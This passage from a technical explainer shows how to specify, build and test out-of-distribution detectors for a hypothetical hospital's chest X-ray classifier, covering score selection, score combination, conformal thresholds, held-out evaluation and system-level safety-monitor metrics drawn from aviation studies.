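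Test sets also differ from the ID data in ways that their names don't describe. Kozyra and Reinert enlarged small pictures to ImageNet's resolution, which can make detection too easy. The Species dataset includes a kind of agaric mushroom as a new class, although "agaric" is already an ImageNet label. BROAD's single-class COCO pictures show how to measure such effects. A shelter that tests its detector on fox photographs from a wildlife website could measure them by adding dog photographs from the same website. If the detector flags the dogs as often as the foxes, it has learned to recognise the website.

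## From a written specification to a tested detector

A designer who knows which scores suit which events still has to set thresholds, combine scores and test the result. A written specification settles many of these choices in advance. For example, a hypothetical hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, and its classifier gives each image one of four labels: no disease, pneumonia, collapsed lung, or fluid around the lung. The hospital wants to detect three kinds of event: scanner faults, diseases that have no label, and two labelled diseases in one image.

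### The fields of a specification

Each field of the specification decides something about the detector or its test.

| Field | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Event category | Which scores to try first, and what the test set contains |
| Inputs to accept despite a shift | Which unusual inputs count as false alarms |
| Examples available | Whether the designer can tune on the events, and how strong a test can be |
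| Expected frequency | What share of the alarms will be real |
| Cost of a miss and of a false alarm | Where the threshold goes |
| Response | Whether the alarm has to name the event, and whether to look for shifts or errors |
| Time allowed | How much computation a score may use, and whether it can wait for a batch |

The hospital fills them in as follows, with the cost of a miss measured in false alarms.

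| Field | Scanner fault | Absent disease | Two diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to accept | Images from the portable scanner | Pacemakers, healed fractures | One disease beside a pacemaker |
| Examples available | 40 real images, many simulated ones | 600 images of six diseases | 2,000 images |
| Expected frequency | 50 images a year, in runs | 500 images a year | 1,500 images a year |
| Cost of a miss | 5 | 100 | 20 |
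| Response | Repeat the image, call a technician | A radiologist reads the image without seeing the label | A radiologist looks for a second disease |
| Time allowed | One minute | One hour | One hour |

For absent diseases, the hospital would therefore accept 100 unnecessary readings by a radiologist to avoid one miss.

Whether a detector should flag an image depends on the specification's list of inputs to accept. Anthony and Kamnitsas treated X-rays with pacemakers as OOD, but this hospital has many patients with pacemakers and wants their X-rays to pass. A test set without pacemakers would miss the false alarms they cause.

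The response determines whether the designer needs shift detection or error detection. A technician has to know about a faulty scanner even if the classifier still labels its images correctly. In the other two categories, any single label is wrong or incomplete, so the two goals coincide. If someone might deliberately alter images, the specification must also state what the attacker knows and can change.

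### Operating conditions and safety standards

A system can reject some unsuitable inputs without a learned score. Safety engineers specify the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. Torens and Gupta (2025) list possible conditions for an aircraft, such as altitude range, lighting, weather and permitted area. The hospital's conditions might be adult patients, frontal views and three approved scanners. A simple rule can check these from the data stored with each image, and it rejects a child's X-ray more reliably than any learned detector.

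The designer should check the training data against the same conditions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) did this for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Before training, they removed the images that fell outside the stated limits on the aircraft's position and angle, which left 7,868 of 12,212 (64%).

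ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a scene. It divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. An event category in a specification describes known hazardous scenarios, even if nobody has seen the specific instances. An event that fits no category is an unknown hazardous scenario. A detector may catch it by luck, but a test built from the specification cannot measure how often. Engineers can only search for such scenarios and add the ones they find to the known group. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles. The distinction is just as useful in hospitals, although neither document applies to them.

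Aviation guidance addresses detectors more directly. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to design systems that can monitor whether inputs stay within the operating conditions, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". The system should also indicate the confidence level of its outputs, check those outputs against specified limits, and record the results.

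Range and distribution require different tests. If a scanner's normal images have brightness between 0.3 and 0.8, a whole day of images at 0.78 is within the range but does not follow the usual distribution.

These objectives do not specify a score or an acceptable miss rate, and EASA describes the concept paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA also took comments on a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper until August 12, 2026, and in a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described that issue as proposed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says EASA's framework gives developers only limited guidance on turning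 assumptions about operation into requirements for a model. A specification like the hospital's is one way to fill part of that gap.

### A score for each category

For scanner faults, simple image statistics are a good first choice. Dario and colleagues' detector computes each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It learns the distribution of each measurement from the training images and flags an image if any of the four is extreme. In tests with artificial corruptions, it flagged at least 98% of images with medium or strong noise, defocus blur or changes in brightness. But it flagged only 19% of images with medium frosted-glass blur, which is also the share of uncorrupted images it flagged.

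The 19% also shows the risk of taking thresholds from training images. This detector's thresholds came from its training images, but the test images showed other runways. The hospital should set its thresholds with recent images from its own scanners.

X-rays have no colour, so the hospital drops saturation. A single dead row of pixels would barely change the other three numbers, so this fault needs its own test, such as measuring the difference between each row and its neighbours.

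Testing images in batches helps detect gradual faults. Suppose a failing X-ray tube raises the brightness by one standard deviation. At a 1% false alarm rate, a test for high brightness detects only 9% of the affected images. The average of 20 patients' images from the same scanner varies about 4.5 times less than a single image, so the same test on averages detects 98% of affected batches. The batch test can't meet the one-minute limit, so the hospital tests single images for severe faults and uses batches to tell the technician about gradual ones.

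The classifier's confidence may be misleading for diseases it wasn't trained on. It may label tuberculosis as pneumonia with near certainty, because the two can look alike. The hospital chooses the relative Mahalanobis distance, which cancels much of the variation that all patients share, such as body size. It takes the features from an encoder pretrained on a broad collection of X-rays, because a network trained on four labels may not learn to represent other diseases. The archived examples help the hospital choose which encoder layer to use.

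The evidence for this choice is only moderate. On photographs, uncertainty scores have usually detected new classes that resemble the training data better than distance scores have, at least on convolutional networks. In Anthony and Kamnitsas's tests on X-rays, the Mahalanobis score did better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but the unknown events were pacemakers and women's X-rays, not diseases. The hospital should therefore also test MSP on the archived diseases.

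MSP is the first choice for detecting two diseases in one image because evidence for both labels splits the probability between them, which lowers the maximum. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that, on photographs containing several known classes, MSP was the best of 17 single scores on a ResNet-50 and the second best on a Vision Transformer. MSP will also flag some images in which a single disease is hard to identify, but a radiologist may want to see those anyway.

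The designer should first ask whether the third category needs a detector. If the hospital can retrain the classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each disease, an image that shows two diseases would have a correct answer, because the classifier could report both.

### Combining the scores

The simplest combination flags an image if any of the three detectors flags it. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate ranges from 1%, if all three flag the same ID images, to 3%, if no two flag the same one. It is 2.97% if the detectors are independent.

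A second approach merges the scores into one number. Guille-Escuret and colleagues did this with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of normal distributions. Let u(x) be the list of scores for input x. The combined score is

s(x) = −log Σ π_j N(u(x); μ_j, Σ_j)

where the weights π_j, means μ_j and covariance matrices Σ_j come from ID data. The score is high if the scores in the list rarely occur together on ID inputs.

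Considering scores jointly can reveal events that no single score would. Suppose two scores each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID inputs, with a correlation of 0.9. A value of 1.5 or −1.5 is fairly ordinary for either score. If the scores are jointly normal, only 1% of ID inputs have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 9.2. The distance is 2.4 for the pair (1.5, 1.5) but 45 for (1.5, −1.5).

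The mixture also counts unusually low scores as evidence that an input is out of distribution, so it can use the low all-layer Mahalanobis scores of pictures of several known classes.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose their scores without OOD examples. When two scores were highly correlated on ID images, they kept the one that better detected the classifier's mistakes. They then fitted ten normal distributions only to held-out images that the classifier had labelled correctly, because misclassified images often have unusual scores even though they are ID.

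The next table gives AUROCs on the Vision Transformer in 2023. The first column of results is for the last-layer Mahalanobis distance, the single score with the best average. The second is for the best single score for each event, which a designer could only choose with hindsight.

| Event | Best single score overall | Best single score for this event | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 97.4% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
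| Attacks | 74.8% | 85.6% | 82.7% |
| Machine-generated | 69.0% | 77.8% | 78.5% |
| Corruptions | 83.3% | 95.6% | 92.8% |
| Several known classes | 63.4% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| Average | 77.6% | 85.8% | 84.4% |

The mixture's average is within 1.4 points of what choosing scores with hindsight would give. The benefit is much smaller on the ResNet-50, where the mixture reaches 73.9% and the best single score reaches 71.9%. The 4.0-point gain that Guille-Escuret and colleagues report is the margin over ReAct, a score that was not the best in their results. On pictures with several known classes, the ResNet-50 mixture reached 60.8%, while MSP alone reached 67.5%. A hospital with a similar network might therefore find fewer images with two diseases if it replaced MSP with a mixture.

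One version of the mixture also takes up to 14 times as long as running the classifier alone. A faster version, which uses five scores that are quick to compute, adds 19% to 25% to the classifier's running time and still averages 82.7% on the Vision Transformer.

A mixture gives every event the same alarm, but the hospital wants to send some alarms to a technician and others to a radiologist. Conformal p-values keep the scores separate and put them on a common scale. The designer sets aside n ID images that played no part in fitting the detector, and calculates for each score s_j

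p_j(x) = (1 + number of these images with a score of at least s_j(x)) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, the new image's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If a new ID image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its p-value is α or less with probability at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores. This probability is an average over possible sets of calibration images.

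To keep the combined false-alarm rate at or below 1%, the designer can flag an image if any of its three p-values is at most 0.33%. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it works however the scores depend on each other. The three thresholds don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to 1%.

The correction can miss an image on which all three scores are moderately unusual. With p-values of 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.9%, none passes the limit of 0.33%. R. J. Simes's rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them, in order, with one third, two thirds and all of the permitted 1% rate. The second value, 0.6%, is below 0.67%, so this rule flags the image. The rule keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 1% if the scores are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence, but this is not guaranteed otherwise. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022)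 combines different scores through conformal p-values and proves a limit on false alarms for the particular calibration set in use.

### Setting the thresholds

When events are rare, most alarms will be false unless the false-alarm rate is very low. Suppose a system processes a million inputs, of which 100 are events, and its detector finds 95% of the events and flags 5% of the other inputs. It raises 95 real alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 of the other inputs.

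A detector can be acceptable even if few of its alarms are real, as long as checking an alarm takes little effort and a miss does serious harm. Suppose the hospital's score for absent diseases has an AUROC of 80%, and the ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. The table gives yearly results for 500 events and 49,500 other images. The last two columns give weighted totals of misses and false alarms, with each false alarm counting as 1.

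| False-alarm rate | Events found | Events missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 500 | 0 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 64 | 436 | 495 | 4,855 | 44,095 |
| 5% | 162 | 338 | 2,475 | 5,855 | 36,275 |
| 20% | 318 | 182 | 9,900 | 11,720 | 28,100 |

Despite its AUROC of 80%, this detector misses two thirds of the events at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the detector is barely worth having. If it is as bad as 100, as in the hospital's specification, the best of these options sends a fifth of all ordinary X-rays to a radiologist.

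The hospital may not have enough radiologists for that. If they can manage 2,500 unnecessary readings a year, the three detectors together can have a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The designer could allow 4% for absent diseases, 0.9% for two diseases and 0.1% for scanner faults, which are rare and less harmful to miss.

The number of calibration images limits how low a threshold can go. With n images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with a threshold of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration images to raise any alarm.

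Even with enough calibration images, the true false-alarm rate can exceed the target by chance. If the designer flags p-values up to 1% with 999 calibration images, the true rate is 1% on average over possible calibration sets, but it is above about 1.6% for one set in twenty. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for choosing a stricter limit that keeps the true rate below a target with a chosen probability. The procedure relies on the true rate following a beta distribution when the score is continuous. In this example, a limit of 0.6% keeps the true rate at or below 1% with a probability of about 93%.

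*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives an upper bound that holds for all thresholds at once, so a designer can try several thresholds on the same calibration images without invalidating the bound.

All of these guarantees assume that future ID images follow the same distribution as the calibration images. If the hospital starts to treat more elderly patients, the false-alarm rate may change, and the designer has to calibrate again. The guarantees also don't cover misses.

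### Testing on events left out of tuning

Testing a detector on the same kinds of event used to tune it overstates its accuracy. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a procedure called OD-test that uses three datasets. The designer fits the detector to ID data, tunes it on one set of outliers, and measures its accuracy on a different set. Shafaei and colleagues ran this test on 308 combinations of datasets for each method.

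An ordinary classifier trained to separate ID images from one set of outliers was nearly perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy on a third dataset was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Methods with more freedom to fit the outliers generally lost more accuracy. ODIN, which has only a few settings to tune, did best on high-dimensional images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%.

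The networks in that study are old, but newer ones have the same problem. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that an extra class for cups and skyscrapers did not reliably identify hamsters.

The hospital can apply OD-test to its six archived diseases. It chooses the layer for the Mahalanobis distance using five diseases, tests on the sixth, and repeats this until each disease has been the test disease once. The designer should report all six results, because the average can be good even if the detector never finds one of the diseases. This test also shows whether a classifier trained on the archived diseases would do better. The classifier would have thousands of parameters and only 600 images to learn from, so it could easily learn to recognize those diseases and little else.

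Related images have to stay on the same side of the split between tuning and testing. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together, because images of one runway are so similar that a random split would leak information. For the hospital, this means keeping all of a patient's images together. If the tuberculosis images come from another hospital, the test set also needs pneumonia images from that hospital, so the designer can check whether the detector has merely learned to recognise which hospital an image came from.

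The number of test events limits what a good result can prove. If a detector misses a share m of events, the probability that it misses none of n independent test events is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for m gives a 95% confidence upper bound on m.

| Test result | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| No misses in 30 events | 9.5% |
| No misses in 300 events | 1.0% |
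| One miss in 300 events | 1.6% |

The bound applies only to events like those in the test. If all 300 images come from one scanner with a broken tube, they show a single fault and provide almost no evidence about how well the detector would catch a broken sensor. Similarly, 300 tuberculosis images provide almost no evidence about detection if the next absent disease is a tumour.

For new diseases, the disease is the more suitable unit. Suppose the detector finds every image of all six archived diseases, and these are a random sample of the diseases the hospital might meet. With 95% confidence, the designer can conclude only that the detector fails on fewer than 39% of such diseases. Another thousand images of the same six would not improve this bound, but images of more diseases would.

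### Counting the whole system's errors

A detector that finds every specified event can still miss many of the classifier's errors. In 2022, Guerin et al. simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID and OOD labels of their test images. They tested it with 27 OOD datasets and two networks. On new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments, because the classifier also mislabelled some ID images. On covariate-shifted and attacked images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images the classifier had labelled correctly.

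The share of remaining errors could be much higher at the hospital. If the classifier mislabels 4% of ordinary X-rays, it makes about 1,900 errors a year on images that contain none of the specified events. The 2,000 images with absent or multiple diseases add about as many errors. A perfect detector for all three categories would therefore leave nearly half of the errors.

Such figures support Guerin et al.'s case for judging a detector by the model errors it stops. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), switching to this test only requires relabeling the test images as "wrong" and "right" instead of "OOD" and "ID". The survey also says developers should measure running time and memory use.

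Fitting the detector only on training images that the classifier labels correctly helps with this goal. Guerin et al. tested this with a detector that stores the range of each feature. Leaving out the mislabelled images raised the average share of errors found from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were real errors stayed at 68%.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures for the whole system. In the simple case where each image is either right or wrong, they are:

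- safety gain: the share of all images that the model gets wrong and the detector rejects
- residual hazard: the share that the model gets wrong and the detector accepts
- availability cost: the share that the model gets right and the detector rejects

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same measures to a monitor for self-driving cars. In 2026, Dario and colleagues used these measures to test three detectors on 2,212 synthetic landing images. The first checks the aircraft's position and angle, the second uses the image statistics described above, and the third looks for unusual values in the last layer of the runway-finding network. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

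| Detectors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Last-layer values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three detectors halve the residual hazard, but mainly because they reject 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the hazard to 12.0%. Of the accepted results, 17.7% are still wrong, down from 20.2% without the detectors. The standard was strict, and a result counted as correct only if the predicted box overlapped closely with the real runway. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that current detectors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

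Whether a detector should reject corrupted images depends on the goal. With the weakest noise, the image statistics rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network still found the runway correctly in 68% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare. Rejecting noisy images would also suit the hospital, where a noisy scanner needs repair anyway.

Another kind of detector might find errors that these three miss. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether a network has represented the features it normally relies on, such as parts of the runway scene. An image can look normal and produce a confident answer even when those features are absent.

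The landing results, like those from BROAD and OD-test, come from prepared datasets in which the researchers already knew the right answers. The hospital can collect its own evidence by running the detector for some months without acting on its alarms. Radiologists would then review the flagged images and a random sample of the accepted ones, because any misses will be among the accepted images. At the 5% threshold in the cost example, about 0.7% of accepted images would show a disease absent from the training data, so a sample of 1,000 should contain about seven.

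The recorded scores are also useful after the trial. EASA's concept paper gives the example of checking whether inputs have drifted from the conditions the developers assumed. If the radiologists find wrong labels on images that fit none of the three categories, such as X-rays taken through a plaster cast, the hospital can add a category to the specification and collect examples for the next test.
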